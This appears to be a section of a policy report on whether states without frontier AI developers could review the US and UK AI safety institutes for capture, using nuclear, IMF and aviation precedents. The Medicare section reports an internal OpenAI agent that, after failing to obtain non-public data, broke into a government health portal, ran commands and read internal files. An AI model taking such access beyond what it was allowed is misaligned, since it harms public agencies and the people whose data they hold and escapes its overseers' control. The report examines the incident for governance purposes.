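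This approach does not work for much of a capture review, because a green light can show the answer only to a question that both sides have agreed in advance. Only a person can judge whether AISI's staff tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities, or whether a manager had a good reason for cancelling a biological test, and that person has to read the transcripts and emails and then ask questions.

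Reviewers will also remember what they read. A reviewer checking whether a jailbreak really worked may have to look at the jailbreak, whereas a warhead inspector can do her whole job without seeing secret information. For records like these, the host would have to rely on security clearances and the reviewer's discretion. It could limit the risk by showing the most dangerous material to only one or two members of the team, while the rest worked from their conclusions.

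Time is the other difficulty. Britain and Norway spent more than two years on preparation and research before the 2010 review conference, but warhead designs do not change every few months. If reviewers spent that long designing a perfect system for one AI model, the institute would by then be working on its successors. Reviewers could start much sooner with a locked room, a random sample of transcripts and an escort.

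## What gives a state without frontier developers standing to review

A state with good reviewers and a workable plan for access can still be refused, because neither CAISI nor AISI has to explain its work to foreign governments. To claim standing, the state might argue that a model has harmed it, that the developer wants to sell in a market it controls, that the developer needs something it supplies, or that both governments have accepted a rule allowing reviews.

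| Ground | Who has it now | What it supports asking for | Who would have to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Australia | An explanation, a remedy and a faster warning next time | Mainly the developer |
| Market | The EU; Australia, if it passes its planned law | Information, tests and changes to a model | The developer |
| Supplies | The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Whatever the buyer will concede | The developer or its government |
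| Agreed rule | Nobody yet | A review of a state's oversight, including its institute | The host government |

### The Medicare breach

Australia has the clearest claim of harm. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. It sent instructions through the portal's public reporting page, and the server ran them without requiring an account or password. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the agent had read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records,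 according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach while reviewing old training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, the team emailed a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff did not notice the email until the next afternoon and did not confirm the vulnerability until 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI safety institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company formally notified the government.

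A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reported that Altman declined to appear. He sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised and agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the company had by then confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents.

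This gives Australia an obvious complaint against OpenAI, though not necessarily a legal case. The Australian Federal Police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor.

A complaint against the US government would be harder to make. The usual precedent is the Trail Smelter arbitration, in which fumes from a Canadian smelter damaged farms in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal held that a state may not let its territory be used to cause serious injury in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Canada paid compensation, and the tribunal set operating rules for the smelter but did not give American officials a right to audit the Canadian agencies that had failed to control it. The Medicare breach also did far less damage than the smelter, and a voluntary UN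 norm from 2015 covers only states that *knowingly* let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. It would be difficult to show that American officials knew about the agent, since its own developer took weeks to document what it had done.

Australia could still ask CAISI whether it had tested this model, whether its agreements cover agents that a developer uses only internally, when OpenAI told it about the breach, and whether it considered warning the Australian government. A friendly government could reasonably expect answers to these narrow questions, but the questions would not justify reading all of CAISI's contracts or checking how it tests for biological weapons risks.

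### What Australia has asked for

Australia has directed its public demands at the companies. On 24 September, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet began a rapid review of the government's own arrangements. The review's *Terms of Reference* cover what AI firms should have to report, how agencies share information and whether current penalties deter such incidents. They also mention Australia's work towards common global standards for reporting safety incidents, but they do not mention CAISI.

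The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November and said it would legislate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that frontier companies operating in Australia would have to secure their models throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated rules. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator would enforce these duties and Australia's institute would assess the models. The government has not yet published a draft law, a start date or a definition of a frontier company.

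According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the parliamentary committee's final report envisages evaluators inside the laboratories with "employee-like access", and suggests that companies training models offshore could meet the same requirements through the network of AI safety institutes.

The suggestion about offshore companies would give Australia a much better reason to review CAISI than the breach does. If an Australian regulator accepted CAISI's evaluation of an OpenAI model as proof that OpenAI had complied with Australian law, it would need to know whether CAISI's evaluations were any good. Australia would then be asking for a review as a user of CAISI's work. CAISI could refuse, but Australia could then reject its results, and OpenAI would have to go through a second evaluation.

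American and European drug regulators assessed each other's inspectorates before agreeing to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories. The US Food and Drug Administration finished assessing the authorities of all 28 EU member states in 2019, and European officials assessed the FDA. The two sides had been inspecting many of the same factories and wanted to avoid duplicate work, so each had a reason to open its files to the other.

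### The EU's power over its market

The European Union already has the kind of law that Australia is planning. Its AI Act applies to general-purpose models that companies place on the EU market, wherever the companies are based. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The developers of these models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

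The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, mainly through the AI Office. Under Article 91, it can demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If that is not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

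A developer that refuses a request for information or access can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €40 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

None of these powers applies to CAISI or AISI. If the AI Office suspects that CAISI tested a model too leniently, it can test the model itself and publish its own view. All it might need from the US government is that it not block access. The EU's long wait for Mythos 5 shows why this matters. An American company that received an EU demand for access and an American order forbidding it would have to disobey one of them.

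The AI Office's own test could reveal a weakness that CAISI missed, but it would not explain why CAISI missed it. The explanation might be in emails between CAISI and the developer, and the Commission could conceivably demand the developer's copies under Article 91. But it may ask only for what it needs to judge the developer's compliance, so a request that was really about CAISI's conduct would invite a legal challenge. The Commission probably could not get CAISI's classified work at all.

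The Act might also have missed the Medicare agent. Its duties depend on a model being placed on the market, and it is unclear how far they cover a model that a company uses only internally. Australia's planned duties would apply to companies and to every stage of development, which should avoid this gap.

Few other states have a large enough market to copy the EU. It has about 450 million people, and leaving its market would cost a developer a lot of money. Australia has only about 28 million people. Kenya has more, but they spend much less on AI, so a company that disliked a Kenyan demand could stop selling there. Even in the EU, a threat to withdraw a popular model would worry businesses that rely on it.

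### Chip-making machines and memory

Companies in some states without frontier developers make things that every frontier developer needs. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Japanese companies supply other essential equipment and chemicals. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in an AI chip and feeds it data.

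Governments have used these supplies to get what they want. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell one extreme-ultraviolet machine to a Chinese customer, but after American pressure it did not renew the licence in 2019, and ASML never shipped the machine. In 2023, largely at the request of the United States, the Netherlands and Japan extended their controls to older kinds of chip-making equipment to slow China's chip industry. No government is publicly known to have made a supply of equipment or memory conditional on safety tests, let alone on a review of CAISI or AISI.

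Two trade disputes suggest how such a threat might go. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. In March 2023 South Korea announced that one of its foundations would compensate the victims, without requiring Japanese companies to pay. This was close to what Japan wanted, and Japan lifted the controls later that month. The controls may not have been the reason for South Korea's decision, because its companies had by then found other suppliers and begun producing more at home, and its new president wanted better relations with Japan. China got a quicker result in October 2025, when it announced broad controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Within weeks the United States agreed to suspend for a year a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies,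 and China suspended the new controls.

So supply pressure can change American policy, including on exports, but China has an economy many times the size of the Netherlands' and was prepared for a long dispute. The Netherlands also depends on the United States for its defence, and ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington an easy way to retaliate.

The pressure would also fall on the wrong companies. ASML sells mostly to chipmakers such as Taiwan's TSMC. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, which sells them to cloud companies, which rent computing power to OpenAI. If the Dutch government withheld machines to influence CAISI, TSMC would suffer first, and OpenAI might notice a year or two later. If South Korea withheld memory chips, the effect would come faster, but it would hurt SK Hynix and Samsung, two of the country's most important companies.

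Land and electricity may be more practical bargaining tools. Piper Alderman reports that Australia's parliamentary committee recommended early model access for Australian agencies when frontier training takes place in Australia, and licences for large data centres. Of these cases, this comes closest to exchanging supplies for oversight. The exchange would be fairly natural because governments already decide whether to approve data centres and on what conditions. But this is only a recommendation, and it would give Australia access to a model rather than to another government's institute.

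Supplies therefore give a state leverage more than standing. A state that threatens to withhold memory chips may get a meeting, but the threat is not a reason for its officials to be the ones who read CAISI's emails.

### Certifying governments

An agreed rule would give a state without frontier developers standing to review others. The most developed proposal, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023), suggests that states set up an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions. The organisation would check whether each government had adopted minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI and was enforcing them, but would not inspect companies or individual models.

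Certification would matter because participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified jurisdiction. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs there. Trager and his co-authors suggest that a state might have to adopt both restrictions to be certified, so that a government that wanted to keep trading with the group would have to help enforce its rules.

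This design comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and individual governments can use safety standards to decide which foreign airlines may fly in. In May 2021, for example, the US aviation regulator reviewed and downgraded its Mexican counterpart, and Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023. Foreign regulators can also resist the United States, as they showed in 2019 when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the US regulator did.

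The other main model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its members send experts to assess one another's laws and how well those laws work. The organisation publishes the results and lists countries with serious weaknesses, and banks then treat those countries as riskier. It began with few members, and more than 200 jurisdictions have now committed to its standards, so a certification scheme for AI would not need every country to join at the start.

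The attraction for a non-host state is that membership alone would give it standing to review. Kenya, for example, would not need to have suffered a breach or to have a market as large as Europe's. An assessment of American oversight would almost have to include CAISI, because CAISI does much of the government's testing.

One of several serious objections is that import bans would be very hard to apply. A bank may use an American model to answer emails, and a carmaker may use one to write software for its brakes. Customs officers can't tell by looking at a car whether its software was written this way, and a ban on every product or service made with such models would stop a large part of world trade. A ban limited to direct access to AI models would be easier to enforce, though companies could still download open-weight models.

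The United States would also have little reason to join. CAISI's tests are voluntary, so the United States would immediately fail a standard that required members to make testing mandatory. The other members would then have to give up the best models or admit that the rule did not apply to the country that made most of them. Aviation is different because a country that refuses Mexican flights can still use other airlines. The financial model has a similar weakness, since the Task Force has never put the United States on either of its lists of weak jurisdictions.

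Trager and his co-authors made their proposal in 2023, when governments had barely begun to agree on what to test. The Network's guidance now supplies some of the missing standards, but it covers test methods rather than how a government should supervise a developer. The proposal also leaves out military AI, which is awkward because both CAISI and AISI now concentrate on national security.

A smaller version might avoid the worst of these problems. The Network's members could agree to assess each other's institutes every few years and to rely only on evaluations from institutes that had passed. Losing recognition would reduce an institute's influence and subject developers to extra tests, but it would not restrict trade in other goods, such as cars. American and European medicine inspectors agreed to audit each other under the same kind of bargain. The United States could still withdraw,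 but developers would have a commercial reason to ask it to stay.

### Middle powers acting together

States that are individually weak on all these grounds might do better as a group. "Middle powers" usually means countries with some influence that can't set the rules alone. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers had to act together, and that Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between the great powers and the largest cloud companies.

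In April, Britain said it would work on AI security with France, Germany and Canada, among others. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, wanted these countries to help shape a technology that the United States and China dominate, according to ARY News. She also insisted that this would not weaken Britain's close relationship with the United States. She described mostly other countries learning from AISI, with nobody checking AISI's own work. The plan might still help a review of AISI, because French, German and Canadian officials who had worked with its staff would know what to ask for.

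Australia has used more ambitious language. Penny Wong, the foreign minister, was due to tell Parliament on 24 November that Australia had helped to shape the international order on nuclear non-proliferation and online safety, and intended to do the same with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to treat AI as key foreign policy challenge*. Australia and China have also agreed to start a dialogue on AI, according to VietnamPlus' *Australia siết chặt quản lý AI và các tập đoàn công nghệ*. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposed, more specifically, that Australia provide the means of checking other states' commitments on AI.

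Wong's comparison with non-proliferation is fair. In 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons, Australia brought together a group of exporting countries to coordinate their controls on the ingredients for such weapons. The Australia Group, which still exists, began with 15 countries, no treaty and no superpower in charge. A review of CAISI differs in that it needs America's permission, while the group's members could restrict their own exports without Iraq's.

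A coalition could combine several grounds. Australia could cite its complaint about Medicare, the EU could cite its market and its right to test models, and the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could cite their supplies. Punishing all of them would also be harder than punishing one. The United States could instead try to divide them by offering early access to a new model to whichever government dropped the request. Japan was publicly grateful for access to Mythos in June, and few governments would easily turn down such an offer.

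### Two objections to reviewers from non-host states

American officials might ask what access a reviewing state would give them in return. If Singapore's staff read CAISI's transcripts of tests on an unreleased OpenAI model, CAISI's staff could read the records of Singapore's data-leak tests, but that would hardly be an equal exchange.

The exchange is more equal in a governance review, since every institute has contracts, hiring rules and managers who decide what to publish. Australia's institute may soon have more for reviewers to examine than CAISI, because it will be helping to enforce a law. But a state such as Ireland can't offer this exchange, because it has no institute in the Network except through the EU.

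Ireland's position on nuclear safety provides a better answer. Ireland has no nuclear power stations, but it belongs to the Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994), as do the United States and the United Kingdom. Each member reports on how it keeps its civil nuclear power stations safe, and every other member may discuss the report and seek clarification. Irish officials can therefore question the British about reactors across the Irish Sea. The treaty gives them this standing because radiation crosses borders, as OpenAI's agent did. But they can only ask about a report that Britain wrote itself, and the Convention gives them no right to go through the British regulator's files.

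The other objection is that a state may want a review for commercial reasons. Australia is again a good example. Its government has a reason to be gentle, because it wants American AI companies to invest there. In December 2025, OpenAI and the data-centre company NextDC announced plans for a A$7 billion site in Sydney. But Australia also wants developers to pay for the writing and music they train on, and a damaging report on American safety testing would help it in those negotiations.

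The EU faces a more direct version of the charge, since fines on American developers go into its own budget. An import ban of the kind Trager and his co-authors propose would raise even more suspicion, because it would remove American competitors from the market.

A reviewer's commercial motives are a good reason to check her conclusions, but they do not make those conclusions false. If she finds that a manager at CAISI cancelled a test after a developer complained, the minutes will show it whether or not her government wants a data centre. Her motives matter more for judgements, such as whether CAISI's staff tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities, so those should come from people whose governments want different things. A French official concerned about Mistral and an Australian hoping for a data centre would probably be biased in opposite directions, and a finding that both signed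 would be hard to dismiss as trade policy.

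## Whether the United States and the United Kingdom would accept a review

Reviewers can read CAISI's files only if the American government agrees, and AISI's only if the British government does. The two governments would probably answer differently. American officials openly oppose international oversight of AI, although they have let foreign experts examine other parts of their government. British ministers want to lead international work on AI safety, but AISI needs American models to test.

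### What American officials have ruled out

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a UN debate that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies (Axios, 2025). He repeated the point five months later in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), adding that AI governance "must be local". Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'* reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Leaders of more than 20 other countries had just called for binding safety measures.

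On a narrow reading, none of this rules out a peer review. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that Kratsios told the Security Council the next day that a "global regulator" would not secure a prosperous future, but that the United States supported international dialogue. A regulator could order a company to withdraw a model, while officials visiting for a peer review would only write a report, which CAISI could ignore.

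The administration has also been more open to working with individual governments than with the UN. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the White House "highly skeptical" of supranational governance but open to closer work with allies on some security problems, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). The United States has stayed in the Network and helped write its testing guidance.

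Still, a president who has attacked "globalist" schemes would find it awkward to explain why Australian officials were reading an American agency's emails. The decision might also fall to the people who have been most outspoken. CNA reported that Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, in the spring of 2026 to help manage CAISI. Cairncross's office asked developers in September to withhold new models from AISI.

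The policy could change. In October, Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and gave it 120 days, until around early February 2027, to recommend a federal response to advanced AI. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* says its work includes standards and how companies report breaches. The force could recommend more testing by CAISI but no review of CAISI itself.

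### Auditors for the companies

The administration has accepted outside scrutiny of AI developers, at least on paper. Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, each participating company is expected to control its models' risks, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and report the results to a committee of its board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves.

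These auditors will examine the companies, not CAISI. If an auditor found a serious weakness in a model CAISI had tested, the finding would raise questions about CAISI's work. But the auditor would have no reason to ask CAISI how it missed the weakness, and no right to an answer.

Burnham's proposed independent experts would also examine only the companies. Both governments think developers should not be the only judges of their own safety work, so a state asking for a review could reasonably ask why the institutes should be the only judges of theirs. The governments could reply that CAISI answers to Congress and AISI to Parliament, which is fair if those legislatures actually examine the institutes' testing.

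### The nuclear reviews

The United States has long let foreigners examine its nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear power stations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, organises peer reviews of such regulators at their governments' request. The NRC's commissioners voted in June 2007 to invite one, after staff had completed a self-assessment, according to its voting record (NRC, 2007).

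The team came to Washington in October 2010. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Report to the United States of America* (2011) lists 14 reviewers from 13 countries, including China, Mexico and Slovenia. The IAEA assembled the team after discussing the proposed members with the NRC. The two organisations also agreed the scope: operating nuclear power stations, emergency preparedness, the overlap between safety and security, and selected policy issues. This excluded, for example, hospitals and factories that use radioactive materials.

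Over two weeks, the reviewers read the NRC's files and its self-assessment, interviewed staff, visited two power stations and watched inspectors at work. They judged the NRC against the IAEA's safety standards and concluded that it was independent. Among their reasons were that the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and that no more than three of the five commissioners could belong to one party. CAISI has no comparable protection, as its director discovered in April 2026 when the administration fired him within days. An American official who read the 2011 report could predict how CAISI would do on the same test. (The NRC might do worse today as well, since Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025 without giving a cause.)

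The reviewers also made criticisms, most notably that other countries generally required power stations to carry out a comprehensive safety review at regular intervals and the United States did not. So an invited review can be critical, though the NRC kept the right to decide what to do about the findings.

The US government asked for a follow-up, which took place in February 2014. All five national experts on that team had taken part in 2010, so they were checking the response to their own advice. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Follow-up Report to the United States of America* (2014), the NRC had dealt with one of the two recommendations and 19 of the 20 suggestions. The follow-up also covered the lessons of the Fukushima accident, which happened five months after the first visit.

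The 2010 team is only partly encouraging for states without frontier developers. Every reviewer came from a country with working nuclear power stations, while Italy, which had closed its own, sent an observer. But Mexico and Slovenia ran American-designed reactors and had no reactor manufacturer of their own. Their officials had learned to regulate the technology by overseeing its use. An Australian regulator who had spent several years overseeing OpenAI's products in Australia would be in a similar position.

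In 2013 an IAEA team of foreign experts reviewed how the United States protects its civil nuclear sites, including the research reactor at NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. The team's report contained security-related information, and governments normally keep such reports confidential. Secrecy alone would therefore be a weak reason for refusing every kind of review, though a reactor's fences and guards are easier to show visitors than an unreleased model.

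The current administration has not abandoned these reviews. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records that the NRC's commissioners approved another on 18 November 2025. The review will cover only radioactive materials, not power reactors. Staff are to wait three years before asking the IAEA for it, so the request will go out about two months before Trump's term ends.

### The IMF and the UN

The United States was much slower to let the IMF assess its financial system. The IMF and the World Bank started a programme of such assessments in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. Participation was voluntary, and the United States had not yet had one when its own banks began to fail. In November 2008 the leaders of the G20, which includes the United States, promised that all members would undergo an assessment.

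IMF assessors then examined American regulators against international standards for banking, securities and insurance, and the IMF published the results in July 2010. IMF staff discussed the scope with the American authorities but chose the assessors themselves. Two months later, the IMF made regular assessments of financial stability compulsory for 25 countries and territories with large financial sectors. These included the United States, which had been declining a voluntary review less than two years earlier.

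The United States has been less willing to accept review of its human rights record. The UN's Universal Periodic Review examines every member state about every five years, whether or not the state asks for it, and the state cannot limit the review to subjects it prefers. Any other UN member can speak, so Cuba or Iran can criticise the United States in public. Three states chosen by lot help to run each review, and the state under review may ask for one of them to be replaced.

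The United States took part in the UN's Universal Periodic Review of human rights in 2010, 2015 and 2020 but did not attend its review on 7 November 2025. Israel was the only country that had previously missed its own review, in January 2013, and it took part later that year. President Trump had already withdrawn the United States from the Human Rights Council, which runs the process. But eleven days after the missed review, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved its next review by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

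| Review of the United States | Who asked | Who set the scope | Who chose the reviewers | American response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear regulator, 2010 | US government | IAEA and NRC | IAEA, after talks with the NRC | Full cooperation |
| Nuclear follow-up, 2014 | US government | IAEA and NRC | IAEA, after talks with the NRC | Full cooperation |
| Financial system, 2009–10 | US government, after a G20 promise | IMF and US authorities | IMF | Took part about ten years after the programme began |
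| Human rights, 2025 | Nobody; fixed UN schedule | UN rules for all members | Open to every UN member | Did not attend |

### What Britain stands to gain and lose

The United Kingdom has been more willing to accept outside review. It invited the IAEA to review its nuclear regulator in 2006, partly to find out whether the regulator was ready to license new reactor designs. Nuclear Engineering International reported that a second team, of ten experts from eight countries, came in October 2009. The UK was also among the first states to go through the UN's human rights review, in 2008. An early invitation does not guarantee a useful review, however. The IMF assessed the UK's financial system in 2002 and found it sound, but five years later customers queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock.

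British ministers also have a reason to invite a review now. Burnham told business leaders in September that he wanted a "single set of global principles and standards" for AI, according to Business Standard. He hopes the G20 will sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027, at the end of Britain's year as president, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. AISI is expected to propose the technical standards, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. AISI would then be writing standards for other countries while the UK coordinates the Network, and governments relying on its judgement might want evidence that developers had not influenced it. If Burnham wants them to see Britain as an "honest broker", opening AISI's files to reviewers would persuade them more than another speech would.

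But he also needs Trump's support, because Britain's plan will require both American and Chinese backing, as Krasodomski argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), published by the think tank Chatham House. Trump might see a review of AISI as a rehearsal for a review of CAISI. He could respond by refusing to sign the compact or by asking American developers to withhold models from AISI again.

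The British government would have little protection against this. After September's dispute over access, Narayan said he was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models because of "the conversations we've had", according to The Indian Express. Access that depends on conversations is easily disrupted. American developers might also object if AISI showed their confidential material to officials from countries where their competitors are based. Ministers could therefore want a review but decide against holding it in 2027.

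AISI's dealings with Parliament are less encouraging. In July 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute as part of an inquiry into AI, business and work. AISI did not confirm a meeting for almost two months, then offered a date in the parliamentary recess, when the committee's members would be unavailable. In the letter *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the chair, Liam Byrne, told AISI's director that this was not how public institutions should work with Parliament and asked for a reply by 15 September.

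The committee's trouble getting a date may have been poor scheduling by a busy institute. The committee wanted evidence about the workforce, not about whether AISI was too close to developers, so AISI had no obvious reason to avoid it. But a Commons committee can summon witnesses and embarrass ministers, and this one still had to write a public letter to get a usable date. Officials from Singapore or Kenya could do neither, so they should get dates, names and a list of documents in writing before they book flights.

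### When governments agree to a review

Governments seem to accept reviews more easily when they can influence the scope. The NRC reviews are the clearest example. According to an NRC staff paper on the follow-up, countries have flexibility in deciding what these reviews cover. The commissioners also had their staff's self-assessment before they sent the invitation, so they had a fair idea of what the visitors would find. This creates a selection problem, because an institute that expects to pass is more likely to invite reviewers than one that has been softening its reports.

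A public failure can persuade a government to accept a review even when it expects a bad result. By late 2008 the American government could hardly claim that its financial regulators needed no outside advice. The US aviation regulator brought in foreign authorities after two crashes of the 737 MAX, an aircraft it had certified as safe.

The AI incidents of 2026 have not led to a review of CAISI, probably because most people blamed the developers. CAISI does not certify models, so when OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, nobody could say that CAISI had approved it. A scandal would be more likely to lead to a review if CAISI had tested the model involved and reported no serious problem, because it would then have to explain that finding.

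Trade can also make a review worthwhile, as it did for the American and European medicine inspectors. If Australia or the EU accepted CAISI's evaluations only if their own officials could check its work, OpenAI and Anthropic might lobby for the review. The administration would probably listen to them more than to the Australian government.

The evidence for this is thin. In the nuclear reviews, the United States issued the invitation, helped set the scope and knew the reviewers' names in advance. It had none of these advantages in the human rights review, so comparing the two cannot show which advantage mattered. Perhaps none did, because Trump's first administration attended the 2020 human rights review under the same rules. The United States also does not always insist on choosing the subject. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, it has to answer other members' questions about its national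 report, and the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* shows how long it has done so.

The cases are also unrepresentative. A review that a government refused privately leaves no report, so refusals are probably more common than they appear. All of these fields had established international bodies and standards, which AI mostly lacks. The NRC's commissioners could vote for a review themselves, while CAISI would need approval from the Commerce Department and probably the White House. The record shows that the United States has no fixed objection to foreign reviewers, but not how likely this administration is to admit them to CAISI.

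### Three offers

States that wanted a review could offer to examine only governance, where they are best qualified and the security risk is smallest. The United States may find a methods review easier to accept, however. Reviewers of CAISI's methods might conclude that its staff should have run each test more often, whereas reviewers of its governance might find out why its director was fired, who in the White House sees its reports, and whether anyone there has asked for changes. The British government would have less to fear from such questions, though AISI is part of a ministry that also wants investment from the companies AISI tests. Either government might agree to show its contracts and publication rules but withhold its ministers' and officials' correspondence. Reviewers should accept that only if they could still compare draft reports with published ones, because otherwise they could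 not confirm that the institute followed its rules.

A host could instead commission the review itself, as the United States did with the NRC. It would issue the invitation, agree the scope and receive the report. The advantage for the Trump administration would be that nobody had imposed the review on it, and it could describe the visit as cooperation between allies.

The host might exclude whatever was most likely to embarrass it. The American government could limit the review to CAISI's published work on Chinese models, leaving out its classified tests of American ones, and the resulting report might be accurate, favourable and nearly useless for detecting capture. Publishing the scope before the visit would at least let outsiders see what was missing. The host should also not pick the reviewers alone. The IAEA picked them for the NRC, but the Network would be poorly suited to doing so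 for AISI, because Britain coordinates it. Another member, such as Canada or Singapore, would have to choose the team.

The remaining offer is mutual review, in which host states examine each other. If AISI and CAISI reviewed each other, each would get something in return, and the reviewers would already understand frontier testing. Their security officials would probably find this arrangement the easiest to approve, because the two institutes have worked together on several models and already share some secrets.

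It would also be the least independent, because AISI depends on American goodwill for access while CAISI doesn't depend on Britain's, which gives the British reviewers more reason to be gentle. Adding China would bring in a reviewer with no wish to flatter CAISI, and the United States did accept a Chinese official on the NRC team in 2010. But the administration's AI Action Plan now calls for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Neither the United States nor China is likely to show the other its tests of unreleased models, either.

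Officials from non-host states could make a British-American exchange more credible. If a Canadian led both teams and a Singaporean read the same files as the British and American reviewers, the two governments would find it harder to keep a private bargain to go easy on each other. They might also accept two outsiders more readily than a team of ten. The outsiders would need the right to publish a dissent, or they would be endorsing a report they could not change.

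The commissioned review looks like the best starting point, and Britain is the more likely host. It could invite a team to examine AISI's governance and a sample of its tests on open-weight models without asking the United States for anything. AISI's contracts with American developers would be harder to review, because the companies might have to agree to their release. The United States might take longer to accept a review, and could start by sending CAISI's staff to review another country's institute. Seven of the NRC officials who helped prepare for the IAEA's 2010 visit had already served on reviews in other countries. Australia's new institute could give CAISI's staff the same experience by inviting them to review it.

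## Publishing findings and getting a powerful state to act on them

A government that lets reviewers in can still leave their report unpublished and ignore it. Before the visit, the review agreement therefore has to settle who owns the report, whether the host may change it, and who will later check what the institute did in response.

### Who owns the report

The host state usually owns the report of a nuclear security review, so it decides whether anyone else can read it. If a British minister commissioned a review of AISI on the same terms, the minister could publish the favourable chapters and withhold the rest.

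The group that organised the review could own the report instead. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, does this through its Working Group on Bribery. The working group's members are the countries that have joined the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, which requires them to make bribing foreign officials a crime. The state under review sees a draft, corrects errors and records its objections, but it cannot stop the other members from adopting the report.

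A host may be less willing to invite reviewers if it has no veto. A reasonable compromise would give the AI institute 30 days to correct facts and point out secrets. The reviewers would then publish on a date fixed in the invitation, with the institute's objections attached. Developers should see only the passages that contain their own confidential information, because commenting on the whole draft would give them the kind of influence that the reviewers are checking for.

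Delays in publication also help the host, which can describe the findings before the public can read them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the anti-money-laundering body, approved its latest evaluation of the United States in October 2026 but held the text back until December to check its quality and consistency (Infobae, *Mónaco, Bulgaria, Costa de Marfil y RD del Congo salen*, 2026). On 6 November the US Treasury announced that FATF had recognised the effectiveness of the American system (Pycraft, *FATF US evaluation 2026*, 2026). This was partly true. The country did well on nine of eleven measures of effectiveness but got the lowest possible rating on the other two, and for 25 days the public could not check the Treasury's account against the text. An agreement for an AI review should bar both sides from describing the findings before publication.

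### Britain and the BAE investigation

In December 2006 the British government and its Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into alleged bribery by BAE Systems, a British arms company, over the Al Yamamah contract with Saudi Arabia. Saudi officials had allegedly threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism, and the government did not deny this in court. The Working Group said in January 2007 that it had serious concerns, and in March it ordered an extra review of the United Kingdom.

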